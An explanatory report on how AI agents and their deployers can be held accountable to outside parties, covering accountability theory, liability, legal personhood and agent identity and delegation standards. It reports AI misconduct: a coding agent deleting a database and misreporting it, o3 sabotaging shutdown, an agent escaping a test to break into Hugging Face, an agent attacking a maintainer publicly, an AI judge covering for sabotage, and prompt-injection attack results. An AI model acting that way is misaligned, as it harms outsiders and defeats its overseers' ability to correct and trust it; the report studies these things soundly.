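# Accountability of AI agents to parties outside the organisation that deploys them

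## What it means to be answerable to an outside party

An AI agent is a system, built on an AI model, that plans and takes actions through tools with little or no human approval of each step. Organisations use agents to write software, answer customers, negotiate prices and buy things. Some of these actions change records or commit money on systems that belong to someone else. Accountability to outside parties concerns whether those parties can find out what happened when an agent acts wrongly, get an explanation from somebody who owes them one, and obtain a remedy.

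Much of this is still at an early stage. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by the research organisation Gradient Institute for the Australian government, draws on conversations with companies in mid-2026. Most of the agents discussed either worked inside the organisation that ran them or dealt with customers under tight restrictions. But Walmart already uses agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate with its suppliers, and since January 2026 some Australian bank customers have been able to let an agent pay with their Mastercard.

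### A cloud renewal, seen by the provider

*When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (Li and Xia, 2026) starts with an ordinary hypothetical case in which a company authorises its agent to renew a cloud service. The agent calls the cloud provider's API, the interface through which one program gives instructions to another. The provider receives a request with valid credentials and sees the effect on its own service.

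That is all it sees. It does not know what the employee asked for or what limits the company put on the agent. Nor can it tell whether something the agent read along the way changed the task, as happens when an attacker plants instructions in a web page and the agent follows them. (Li and Xia note that the research on such attacks shows they are possible, not how common they are.)

Suppose the company now objects. It says that it meant to renew for one year and the agent bought three, or that it had withdrawn the agent's permission that morning. The provider asks for evidence, and the company sends the agent's log. But the log sits inside the company's trust domain, meaning the systems, keys, rules and records that one authority can change without another's consent. If the provider accepts the log, it is taking the company's word about its own conduct. Meanwhile, the provider has to honour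 the renewal, put it on hold, reverse it or dispute it.

None of this would arise if the company were only checking its agent against its own internal policy, because one authority would hold the instruction, the limits and the log, and could settle the matter by consulting them.

### Actor, forum and consequences

Much of the AI literature takes its definition of accountability from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of European Union institutions. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum is the person or body to which the actor answers, such as a court, an auditor, a parliament, a professional association or sometimes a journalist. Because the forum need not be the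 actor's boss or client, the definition can cover accountability to outside parties.

Scholars have disputed whether accountability requires the last element, the possibility of consequences. Some think that reporting, explaining and debating are enough. Bovens argues that an actor who faces no possible consequences is just volunteering information. The consequences can be informal, though, such as bad publicity, and someone other than the forum may impose them. An ombudsman, for example, often has no power to punish anyone but still gets people redress.

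*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) and *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) apply Bovens's scheme to AI. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, adds the standards by which the forum judges, and treats the accountability relation as absent if any element is missing. Not everyone would start from Bovens's scheme, and *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) describes the concept of accountability as still unsettled. The scheme is attractive because one can check a real arrangement against it element by element.

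If the company is the actor and the cloud provider is the forum, they have a relationship because the provider holds a named customer account. The company has to explain its agent's actions to the provider only if the service contract requires it; a valid request does not create that duty by itself. Any explanation will rely on the log, which may record every step the agent took without showing that those steps were within its instructions.

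It is also unclear whose conduct needs explaining. The employee wrote the request, someone in IT set the limits, another firm trained the model, and a poisoned web page may also have influenced what the agent did. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. Courts often avoid it by holding the organisation as a whole to account and leaving it to deal with its own people. The provider can try the same, but this may not work if the company blames a supplier. Nguyen and colleagues, who analysed 27 interviews with AI professionals alongside the academic literature, concluded that every boundary between firms gives each firm a chance to blame the next. One engineer they interviewed compared this to Boeing blaming a parts maker.

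The provider can ask questions but cannot check the answers. It can judge whether the credentials are genuine, but not whether the renewal fell within the agent's delegated authority, which is the permission, with its limits and duration, that a deployer or user gives an agent to act for them. Unless the contract covers the point, there is also no agreed standard for deciding whether a withdrawal of permission takes effect before the provider hears about it.

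Consequences are the only element of accountability that the provider firmly controls. Because it runs the service, it can suspend or reverse the renewal immediately, but it is not in a position to judge whether the renewal was proper. The company faces the same difficulty in reverse if it wants to know why the provider acted on a permission the company had already withdrawn, because those records are in the provider's trust domain.

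### What accountability is not

People use several related words as if they meant the same as accountability, and the closest is responsibility. English separates the two, and *New Forms of Accountability and EU-Governance* (Bovens, 2007) notes that Dutch has a similar pair of words built on the verb for answering. Whoever had the duty or made the choice is responsible, whether or not anyone can call on them to explain it. The employee who wrote a careless instruction is partly responsible for the three-year renewal, though the provider may never learn that employee's name.

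Legal liability is the kind of consequence that a law, a contract or a court attaches to an event. It doesn't require an explanation, so a court might order the company to pay for all three years even if nobody ever establishes why the agent chose them. An organisation can also give a full account and owe nothing.

Transparency gives outsiders information about what an agent did, but it does not oblige anyone to answer for it. The company could hand over its entire log and then ignore every question about it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) offers some evidence that the field has put more work into transparency than into answerability. It examines 63 public documents about agent systems, mostly research papers. Of these, 37 clearly described how the system records an agent's actions, but only 2 clearly described a way to undo or repair an action's effects, and only 1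 clearly described how a person could challenge an action and have it reviewed. That one was a general paper on contestable AI and did not describe a working agent.

The counts should be read with some care because Shi and DiFranzo picked documents rich in technical detail, one person did the main coding, and companies may have complaint procedures they do not publish. Many documents also got partial credit for mentioning recovery (38) or some form of challenge (28) without giving details. Still, outsiders have to work from what is public, and there it is far easier to learn how an agent keeps records than how to dispute what it did.

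One party can trust another with or without good reason. The provider might honour the renewal simply because the company has paid its bills for ten years, accepting a risk without receiving an account of anything. A trust score is a number meant to summarise how reliably an agent has behaved or is likely to behave, and it informs the same kind of decision.

Control is broader than accountability. Bovens includes in it the orders, budgets and rules that direct conduct beforehand, whereas accountability mostly comes after the act. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* agrees about this timing. A spending cap that stops the agent from buying more than one year is control, and it works without anyone explaining themselves to the provider. The two affect each other, since people who expect to face questions later tend to act differently now.

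### The parties and what each can see

The renewal has two obvious parties and several less obvious ones. The last two rows of the table add a stranger and a score, which are not in Li and Xia's case.

| Party | In the cloud renewal | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer: trains the model on which the agent runs | An AI company | How it trained and tested the model; sometimes the text that passes through it | Change, restrict or withdraw the model |
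| Deployer: puts the agent to work and sets its task and permissions | The company | The instruction, the limits and its own log | Narrow or revoke permissions; stop the agent |
| User: asks the agent for something | The employee | The request and whatever the agent reports back | Correct or stop the agent, if the deployer allows it |
| Relying party: must decide whether to accept the agent's identity, claim or action | The cloud provider | The request, the credentials and the effect on its own service | Honour, hold, reverse or dispute the renewal |
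| Affected stranger: suffers harm without having chosen to deal with the agent or its deployer | Someone whose details sit in files on the service | The harm, and perhaps not its cause | Complain, after finding out to whom |
| Score provider: computes and publishes trust scores | A firm that rates the agent, if the provider consults one | Records and reports that others send it | Publish, raise or lower a score |

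One organisation can hold several of these roles. A sole trader who runs an agent is both deployer and user, and some developers deploy their own agents.

The parties also need different information about the same event. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a developer looking for a fault wants the full sequence of steps, while a stranger may need to know only which action affected them, who authorised it, which organisation is responsible and where to ask for a correction. Sending strangers the complete log would not help them much and could expose other people's data. In their example, a booking agent cancels another passenger's trip. The person who gave the agent permission has the interface, the settings and the log, but the passenger who needs the seat back has none of these and may not know that an agent was involved.

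### Three tiers of governance

How full an account even a willing deployer could give depends on where its agent works. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents. Their tiers concern dealings between agents, and the cloud provider's API may be an ordinary program, but the division applies here well enough.

In the first tier, singular governance, one organisation sets the permissions of every agent in the system, controls the network they share and can shut any of them down. It trusts the agents because it knows where they came from. If the company in the renewal case also ran the cloud service, and both agents were its own, it could look up the instruction, compare it with the limits and cancel the order. Even so, when several agents pass work along a chain, the organisation may not be able to tell from their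 separate records which one went wrong, and agents can act faster than anyone can review their actions.

Under federated governance, the second tier, several organisations put their agents into a shared environment and accept common rules, which they either negotiate among themselves or take from an operator such as a marketplace. An agreement covers issues including liability and disputes, and shared infrastructure handles functions including identity and message formats. The organisations now rely on this framework to trust each other. Each deployer still governs its own agent, but it cannot inspect the others' agents or take back a commitment on its own.

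Reid and colleagues use an invented purchase to show how a company can lose the power to cancel what its agent has done. A buyer authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware. A few days into the negotiation, the buyer realises that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit in its own access system. The agent closes the deal above the new limit because it checked its authority only once, at the start. Within a single company, an administrator could cancel the purchase. Here the deal is already complete and involves another organisation, so the buyer's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process. The buyer could have prevented this by making its agent check its authority again before closing. A cooling-off period would also have helped, but the marketplace would have had to provide it.

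In open environments, the third tier, agents meet on public infrastructure with no common authority. Reid and colleagues advise deployers to assume that any counterparty may be hostile. A deployer can restrict its agent's tools so that the agent can do little damage, or it can adopt voluntary standards for identity and reputation and deal with others who have done the same. The infrastructure behind such standards is mostly immature. Reid and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a purchasing agent picks a product-comparison tool from a public directory, and the tool skews its results or harvests the data passing through it. No review board exists to remove the tool, and the deployer has no forum for a complaint.

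Reid and colleagues say that an organisation enters a tier through its own deployment decisions, but elsewhere they warn of a case that does not quite fit this account. A company may build a service agent for human customers, who then start sending agents of their own. The company is now dealing with agents it does not govern, even though it has changed nothing.

The tiers describe the deployer's reach, and each leaves an outsider in a different position. Under singular governance, the deployer holds nearly all the evidence needed for a full account, but an outsider may have no right to demand one. Federated governance gives members a forum for disputes, but an affected outsider is not a member, and the evidence is scattered across the members' separate trust domains. In the open tier, both the forum and the evidence may be missing.

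An incident that Nguyen and colleagues analysed shows how quickly an agent can move from the second situation to the third. An agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. After the project rejected the code, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on one of the maintainers. It used a human-seeming identity on the code-hosting site GitHub, on a blog and on X, and nobody could identify its operator for over a week. The maintainers could enforce their decision about the code because they control what goes into the library, but they could not control what the agent posted on a blog. During that week, the maintainer it had attacked could question only the agent.

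## Whether the agent itself can be held to account

The agent in the matplotlib incident could produce answers, but that does not make it an accountable actor. The argument that only people and organisations can be accountable runs as follows:

1. An accountable actor must be able to explain its conduct.
2. It must persist, so that the consequences reach the one that acted.
3. It must be open to sanctions that change conduct.
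4. Whoever runs an agent can copy, reset or replace it, and agents usually own nothing.
5. Accountability must therefore fall on the people and organisations behind the agent.

That agents own nothing is only a fact about how people set them up at present, and several proposals would change it.

### Explanations

Agents readily explain their actions, but an explanation is another output of the model and may not match what drove the action. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) mentions a coding agent that deleted a company's production database in 2025, during a freeze on changes, and then wrongly reported that the data was unrecoverable. The paper also points out that two copies of a model can behave alike while pursuing different goals, so even a long record of behaviour may not show why an agent acted. Some experiments it cites suggest that models can describe parts of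 their own decision-making accurately, but an outsider has no easy way to tell which explanations are accurate.

People also give false or mistaken reasons, and we still hold them to account. Courts and auditors check what people tell them against other evidence. They could check an agent's explanation the same way, and it might at least point them to the right records. So the need for an explanation does not by itself prevent agents from being held to account, but the forum would depend on whoever holds the records, usually the deployer.

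### Copies and continuity

*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) notes that a language model often retains nothing from one call to the next. Any apparent continuity in an agent usually comes from the software around the model, which somebody can wipe or copy. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) compares a sanctioned agent that clones itself under fresh credentials to a phoenix company, whose owners close it to escape its debts and start again under another name. Starting again under a new identity is much harder for a person, who cannot easily change their body or the people who know them.

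A company can persist in the way accountability requires, even though it is not a natural person. It can replace every employee and remain the same company, because the law treats it as one. Leibo and colleagues suggest something similar for agents: a registration certificate that an agent would need to do business and that a court could revoke. This would require a registry that could recognise when a new application came from an agent whose certificate had been revoked, and counterparties willing to refuse to deal with unregistered agents.

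Sanctioning an agent might still punish the wrong copy of it. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna is blamed for whatever either of them does. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna does not deter Betty. If both are content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will willingly confess so that Betty can carry on. A court would have to know which copies of an agent share a goal before it could deter them.

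### Sanctions

DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the example of an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could get the run to finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or dropping a diagnostic, which would hide the error. A scientist tempted to do this knows it could damage their career, but the agent has no career to damage. Engineers can retrain it, restrict its tools or shut it down afterwards, but DeBardeleben regards all of this as engineering feedback. He uses the term "accountability asymmetry" to describe how the people and institutions responsible for the system bear the consequences, while the component that selected the action has nothing at stake.

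One possible reply is that revoking an agent's access, retraining it or taking a deposit serves many of the same purposes as a sanction. Leibo and colleagues list several such purposes, including deterring others, taking a faulty agent out of operation and correcting it. Revocation and retraining can serve the last two even if the agent does not anticipate them.

Deterrence is harder, though Arbel and colleagues argue that it requires neither consciousness nor fear. An agent pursuing a goal already adapts to obstacles, so a competent one will avoid a penalty that would interfere with that goal. They have built an interactive simulation in which readers can watch language models respond to changing legal penalties. Deterrence works only if the agent learns of the penalty while it is working and the penalty obstructs its goal. Few deployers meet both conditions today.

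DeBardeleben accepts that future systems might respond to penalties, but doubts that anyone should build them that way. An agent with a strong interest in its own survival or reputation might resist shutdown or conceal its defects. Some evidence supports this worry. Arbel and colleagues describe 2025 experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more when told that they were the only copy and would never run again.

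### Does liability come too late?

If agents cannot bear the consequences, the natural alternative is to make the deployer bear them. DeBardeleben thinks this is necessary and does not want to shift blame from the deployer to the machine. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He objects to saying that the agent went rogue, because it was still pursuing the objective OpenAI had given it, after OpenAI had reduced the agent's refusals and relied on containment that failed.

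He argues that liability has to take effect beforehand, through preventive controls and reviewable records. Otherwise, he writes, "it arrives mainly as a postmortem fact". For example, suing the laboratory afterwards does not stop the agent from dropping the diagnostic.

The standard economic answer is that a deployer who expects to pay for harm will take precautions before any harm happens. Suppose a precaution costs c and reduces the chance of a loss L by d. Victims succeed in recovering their losses with probability q, and the deployer has assets A with which to pay. A deployer who cares only about money will buy the precaution if

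c < d × q × min(L, A).

Suppose requiring a second approval for large purchases costs a deployer $5,000 a year and cuts the annual chance of a $1 million loss from 2% to 1%. The requirement prevents $10,000 of expected harm a year, so it is worth having, and a deployer certain to pay for any loss in full would adopt it. If victims can prove their case only 40% of the time, the requirement saves the deployer $4,000 a year, so the deployer would not adopt it. The same is true if victims always win but the deployer has only $300,000, because the requirement then saves it $3,000 a year.

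So liability can influence the deployer's choice of controls before any harm occurs, but its influence weakens when outsiders cannot prove what happened or the deployer cannot pay. The calculation also leaves out much of what lawsuits do. Drawing on nearly ninety interviews, settlements and internal company records, Nora Freeman Engstrom and Lisa Qian found that lawsuits expose hidden risks, help organisations learn about themselves and bind them to new rules (*Engstrom & Qian on How Tort Law Drives Change*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026). Their study concerns tort law in general rather than AI agents, and these effects often begin with a claim about harm that has already occurred, so they help later victims more than the first.

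DeBardeleben is therefore right about the moment of action, but his point is weaker as a criticism of liability itself, because liability might induce a deployer to buy the kind of system he recommends. In that system, one component proposes a change, another criticises it, a gate holds sensitive actions for approval, and an auditor later looks for patterns across many actions. He concedes that this can fail when the components share a blind spot. In a simulation by the AI company Anthropic, an AI judge declined to report another agent's sabotage because it shared that agent's objection to the work. The system also sits inside the deployer's trust domain, so it may prevent harm to outsiders without giving them anyone to question.

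### Who answers for a chain of agents

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, also places responsibility on the owner, but by a different argument. Burgess works in Promise Theory, which studies systems made of independent actors. In this theory, a promise is any signal of what an actor intends or is for, so even a door handle counts as promising to open a door. The theory's basic rule is that an actor can make promises only about itself. This rule leads to what Burgess calls the Downstream Principle, that whoever receives an offer or a request decides whether to accept it and is responsible for that decision, just as the catcher determines whether a thrown ball is caught.

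In an AI agent, the language model returns a recommendation, and the surrounding software chooses whether to act on it. A bad recommendation or a false result from a tool therefore does not excuse the agent, which could have rejected either. Burgess gives the agent's owner "ultimate responsibility", but he also gives the end user final responsibility for choosing to use the service. When the owner and the end user are different people, his account leaves unclear which of them a victim should pursue.

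The principle also has an awkward result in the cloud renewal. The provider is downstream of the company's request, so the principle makes it responsible for accepting the request, even though it could not check the employee's instructions. The result is odder still for an affected stranger, who accepted nothing. Burgess does make the agent responsible for cleaning up any mess involving third parties, but an agent without money can do that only at its owner's expense.

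Long chains of agents make it even harder to hold an owner accountable. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) quotes Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center on a case where an agent spreads a task across thousands of subagents and no human can easily reconstruct the decisions. If one company owns all the subagents, it can answer for the result without knowing which one caused it. If they have different owners, each of whom accepted something from the one before, "the owner" no longer identifies a particular party. Burgess admits that such a chain may have no unique logical end and that a court may have to settle for a compromise. He also suggests that people might come to treat a sufficiently complex agent first as an artefact, then as a minor and eventually as a responsible individual.

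To make things simpler for victims, the law could let them claim from the deployer that started the task and leave that deployer to recover from the other parties involved, much as vicarious liability lets people claim from an employer for what an employee did. The deployer, which has contracts and records, would then have to find out who was at fault.

### One fraud among a thousand copies

Suppose an operator runs a thousand copies of one purchasing agent, with the same model and instructions. One copy, without being asked to by the operator, sends a supplier a false payment confirmation and obtains $40,000 of goods. If someone wanted to hold the agent itself to account, what could they sanction?

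Shutting down the copy gives the supplier nothing. It reduces the operator's capacity by a thousandth until the operator starts another copy, perhaps a minute later. The new copy has the same model and instructions, so it is about as likely to commit fraud as the old one.

Retraining the model or rewriting its instructions could change all thousand copies, and might be the best way to prevent another fraud. But it would not repay the supplier, and the operator might regard it as routine maintenance. It could also miss the cause if a malicious message had reached only the one copy.

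The operator would certainly notice if all thousand copies were suspended. Burgess asks whether one would hold every version of a machine responsible for what a single example did, and apparently expects the answer no. That answer seems right about blame. But suspending the copies need not mean blaming them, just as a manufacturer can recall a car model without blaming the cars. If the fault may lie in the shared model or instructions, there is good reason to stop the other 999 copies until someone has checked, although some of the burden will fall on their honest customers.

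A deposit protects the supplier better, but how much better depends on its size. If each copy carries a $1,000 deposit, the operator forfeits $1,000 and keeps $40,000 of goods. A deposit of $50,000 per copy would cover the loss but tie up $50 million across the fleet. A single $1 million deposit shared by all the copies would cover this fraud and tie up a fiftieth as much money, but it would run out if thirty copies did the same thing at once, which is a real possibility because they share a model.

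The sanctions that matter to the operator are those that take its money or stop its business. The operator supplied the deposit and would have to replace it if it were lost, even if the deposit were called the agent's property. An agent built to conserve its funds might still take more care. An operator that can abandon its registered identity and start again under a new one may also escape the loss of reputation.

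### Legal personality

Some authors would nonetheless let victims sue the agent itself. Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, so an agent might owe damages without having the right to vote. One of their precedents is maritime law, which lets a claimant sue a ship and have a court sell it if the owners do not appear. This does not deter the ship itself, but it gives the claimant an asset to recover from when the owners are out of reach. Another precedent is the *peculium*, a fund that a Roman slave owner set aside for a slave's business dealings, which also capped the owner's liability. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) finds the law of slavery a poor basis for the argument, but accepts that legal systems could create corporate structures for AI, provided that any limit on liability is transparent.

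Arbel and colleagues propose an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property and be sued in its own name, and each of its acts would carry a digital certificate traceable to its registered owners. The owners would normally risk only what they had invested. Arbel and colleagues expect the AI managers to try to avoid having to pay damages, because they would need the company's money for computing power. This is a prediction about how A-corps would evolve, and nobody has yet tested it on one.

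A draft Delaware law may test whether an AI agent itself can be held to account. It would create, within a supervised trial, an "artificial intelligence company" managed by an AI agent. PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* reports that each company would have one human or organisational member, who would have to keep it adequately funded and would lose limited liability for underfunding it or using it for fraud. Supporters writing in Fortune (2026) argue that this form of company gives people seeking damages a defined party to claim against. Spotlight Delaware, a local news outlet, reports that the liability shield is the incentive to take part. The draft would also exempt many of the records that companies submit from public disclosure, leaving outsiders with less information. Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026) reported on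 19 November that nobody had yet introduced the draft in the legislature.

Critics doubt that a new legal person would have anything to pay with. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) adds that the AI companies are already legal persons whom a victim can sue, and asks whose obligations would survive if two AI systems merged. Claudio Zucca, in a paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), points out that a business can easily be split into many thinly funded entities. If the operator in the thought experiment put each copy into its own company with $1,000, the supplier could claim the $1,000 in one company but not the $999,000 in the others. Zucca thinks limited liability could still work if the law combined the liability of entities under common control and required developers to pay for harm from defects in their models and hold capital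 to cover it.

*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) adds a moral objection, arguing that personhood for frontier AI would be unjustified and disastrous, partly because these systems are unlikely to be conscious. Lack of consciousness counts more against human-like rights than against a company-like status, since companies are not conscious either. Governments have mostly been wary of granting either. The European Union has dropped its idea of "electronic personhood" (*Toward Web 4.0*, 2026). *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports on a bill that would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

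The strongest case for giving agents legal personality is an agent with no owner left, such as one that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. With no owner to hold responsible, seizing the agent's funds might be the only remedy. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes to prevent this situation by refusing to register agents with unclear ownership and letting an agent's credentials lapse once it loses its principal. Systems that check credentials would then reject the agent. It could still operate wherever nobody checks, and the proposal would not compensate anyone it had already harmed.

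## Establishing whose agent it is and what it was allowed to do

Checking an agent's credentials helps only if the service knows what they establish. When the cloud provider receives a renewal request, it would like to know whom the agent acts for, what authority that party gave it, and which model and instructions it is running. A valid credential that establishes one of these facts may not establish the others. For example, an agent that belongs to the company can order more than the company allowed. An agent that keeps within its limits can be running on a model that an intruder swapped in. An agent can also run exactly as its owner set it up even though nobody outside can find the owner.

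### What a service sees today

Many agents act as their users. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a whitepaper from the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for logging in online, describes agents that work through a person's browser and that the online service cannot detect.

*AI Identity* (2026) traces the problem to OAuth 2.0, the protocol that lets someone give one application access to their account with another, for example so that a calendar can read flight bookings from an airline. OAuth assumes that a person is there to consent and that permission passes only once, from one application to one service. An agent may take steps that nobody foresaw when the person consented, and it may hand part of the job to another agent. If a company uses OAuth for agents without modifying it, the agent either reuses the person's token or holds a long-lived key that permits far too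 much. In both cases, the service has no reliable record of who acted under whose permission.

An agent can also state its name in each request. But Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *IDs for AI Systems* that an attacker could copy the name.

### How a stranger can check a delegation

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose extending OAuth so that a service can verify that it is dealing with an agent, whom the agent acts for, and what that person has permitted. Together with a certificate from the company, their design would work like this in the cloud renewal:

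1. The agent's software generates two linked numbers: a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it can give to anyone. It signs the renewal request with the private key. The provider uses the public key to confirm that the holder of the private key signed this exact request and that nobody has altered it since.
2. The company issues a certificate, a signed statement that this public key belongs to one of its agents. The provider has held the company's own public key since the company opened its account, so it can check the certificate.
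3. The employee signs a delegation token, a small file that refers to both the employee's login and the agent's identity. It lists what the agent may do, when the permission ends and where a service can find out whether the employee has withdrawn it.
4. The provider's software compares the order with the token. If the token allows renewals of up to twelve months, the software refuses a three-year order. It also refuses an order that arrives after the employee has withdrawn permission, provided that it checks for withdrawal when the order arrives and not just when the agent first connects.

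A signature alone would not establish whose agent it is, because a fraudster can generate keys too. The certificate connects the key to the company, but anyone who stole the private key would pass the check until the company revoked the certificate. The token shows the limits somebody wrote down, which may not be the limits the employee had in mind.

South and colleagues spend much of their paper on that last difficulty. Ordinary software cannot enforce an instruction such as "renew our cloud service". They suggest that a language model turn the instruction into formal rules, which the employee then reviews. They prefer rules about resources, such as which accounts and files the agent may touch, to rules about tasks, because software can enforce resource rules even if someone has tricked the agent. They concede that reviewers will miss errors, and that people who receive too many requests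 for approval stop reading them. If the employee approves a rule that permits any length of renewal, the three-year order will arrive with a valid delegation. The provider could then prove that the company had authorised the order, which is much better than taking the company's word for it, but it still would not know what the employee wanted.

None of these steps shows what the agent is running. The computer that hosts the agent can show this by sending an attestation, which is a signed statement about an agent or its actions. Here it would list the model, the tools and the standing instructions, and the provider would compare them with a list the company approved earlier. To keep the instructions private, the company can instead send a hash, a short fingerprint computed from their text. The hash changes if anyone edits the instructions.

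### Chains and copies

When the company's agent passes the job to a second agent, the provider has to check every delegation in the chain. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common login standard, would require services to do this, and would require each delegation to carry no more permission than the one before it. *AI Identity* reports that there is still no standard format for such chains, and that both the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and industry guidance treat this as an obstacle to adoption by companies.

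A chain can also follow these rules and still produce the wrong result. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, worry that each agent will carry out any request that does not trip a safety filter, so small misunderstandings pass down the chain unchallenged. The employee might ask for the cheapest renewal, the first agent might pass this on as the lowest monthly price, and the second might find that the lowest monthly price comes with a three-year term. Assuming the original delegation did not mention contract length, nobody's permissions grew.

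A certificate for "the company's purchasing agent" does not help much if the company runs a thousand copies of it and somebody has hijacked one. Chan and colleagues therefore propose identifying each instance, which is roughly one user's continuous session with one AI system. The ID would combine a unique identifier with attributes such as documentation of the system, a record of past incidents, and links to any agents that the instance created or was created by.

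To rely on such an ID, an outsider needs to know that nobody altered it in transit, that its stated author wrote it, that it belongs to this particular instance, and that the author is trustworthy. Existing cryptography can establish the first three. Chan and colleagues do not address whether the attributes are accurate, although they note that as of April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document describing the system. They also admit that users could break the links between instances by copying text from one to another by hand.

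*AICID* (2026) is a prototype of a simpler registry, for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers. It gives each system a permanent number and a public page listing its base model, version and human operator, so readers have someone to contact. But a number on a paper does not prove that the registered system did the work. Chan and colleagues make the same criticism of ORCID, the numbering scheme for human researchers.

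### Standards still in draft

In February 2026, the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how organisations could apply existing identity standards to agents. NIST (2026) invited comments until 2 April on how to identify, authorise and audit agents, and how to stop them or their owners from denying what they did. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the project concerns agents in enterprise settings and should produce a practical guide. The project may improve companies' records, but it is less clear that it would help outsiders who have no contract with the company.

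The OpenID Foundation's work on agents comes from a community group that will not draft formal standards itself, according to Biometric Update's *OpenID forms group to address silos between AI and identity communities* (July 2025). Poorly defined areas at the time included how an agent should assert its identity to an outside server. After the 2025 whitepaper, the group responded to a separate NIST request about securing agents (OpenID Foundation, *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security*, 2026).

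More detailed proposals have gone to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) explains how to use existing protocols for agents and does not define new ones. Its authors include employees of OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta. *OpenID Connect Agent Identity Claims for Autonomous AI Agents* (Sharif, 2026) would add standard fields to login tokens to record who owns an agent and what it is authorised to do. Both are drafts that expire in early 2027 unless their authors renew them.

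### Signed purchase mandates

Limits are easier to write down for a purchase than for most tasks, because much of what matters is the item, the price and the date. A purchase mandate is a delegation token, signed by the buyer, that states what the agent may buy, for how much and until when. The seller or payment company checks the order against the mandate before taking the money.

South and colleagues describe giving an agent a credit card number and asking it to stay within a budget. The budget holds only as long as the agent behaves as expected and nobody manipulates it. If the booking service instead stores the card and enforces the limit, a confused agent cannot overspend.

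The payments industry has started work on shared rules. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* reports that the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, announced two groups on 28 April 2026. They are meant to define how agents verify a user's intent and carry out transactions. Google donated its Agent Payments Protocol to the effort, and Mastercard contributed a framework named Verifiable Intent.

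Even a perfect mandate proves only that the buyer agreed to its limits. A mandate for "running shoes under $150" covers a pair in the wrong size. In Reid and colleagues' example, a buyer of server hardware lowered its limit from $20,000 to $10,000 partway through a negotiation. A mandate signed at the start would still permit $20,000 unless the buyer revoked it and the seller checked again before closing. The contract and the law would then determine who pays for the mistake.

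### Testing the checks against attacks

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, built a version of these checks and measured what they stopped in a simulation of eight organisations, each with five agents handling work such as admissions, financial aid and student records. Each organisation issued certificates to its own agents and accepted the others' certificates, with no common authority above them.

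Before an agent acted, software outside its model checked the signature on the request, the sender's certificate and the agent's configuration. Further rules applied whenever an agent read or changed a database. An agent could not change records on behalf of another organisation, process the same transaction twice or export records in bulk from the financial aid office. A separate component logged actions without blocking any.

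Nguyen and Husain ran 14 types of attack, using two of the eight organisations. They planned 75 trials of each type, with five wordings each tried three times on five models. A panel of five AI judges voted on whether each attack had failed.

| Type of attack | Check aimed at it | Stopped with no checks | Stopped with all checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no credentials | Signature | 20% | 100% |
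| Stolen or forged certificate | Certificate | 53% | 100% |
| Expired certificate | Certificate | 54% | 100% |
| Certificate from the wrong organisation | Certificate | 75% | 100% |
| Compromised partner organisation | Certificate | 37% | 100% |
| Substituted model | Configuration | 0% | 100% |
| Tampered tool | Configuration | 79% | 100% |
| Altered standing instructions | Configuration | 27% | 100% |
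| Changing records for another organisation | Permission | 15% | 71% |
| Repeating a completed transaction | Permission | 15% | 75% |
| Bulk export by an insider | Permission | 96% | 81% |
| Agent told to disregard its role | None | 44% | 67% |
| Instructions hidden in data | None | 51% | 52% |
| Combining private data from two offices | None (log only) | 31% | 32% |
| All 14 types | | 43% | 84% |
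| The 11 types tested consistently | | 40% | 80% |

The last row is the safer summary. Nguyen and Husain tested the expired certificate, the certificate from the wrong organisation and the altered instructions against only the baseline and the check they expected to work, and inferred the other results. Both overall figures also depend on which attacks they chose to include, so the individual rows are more informative.

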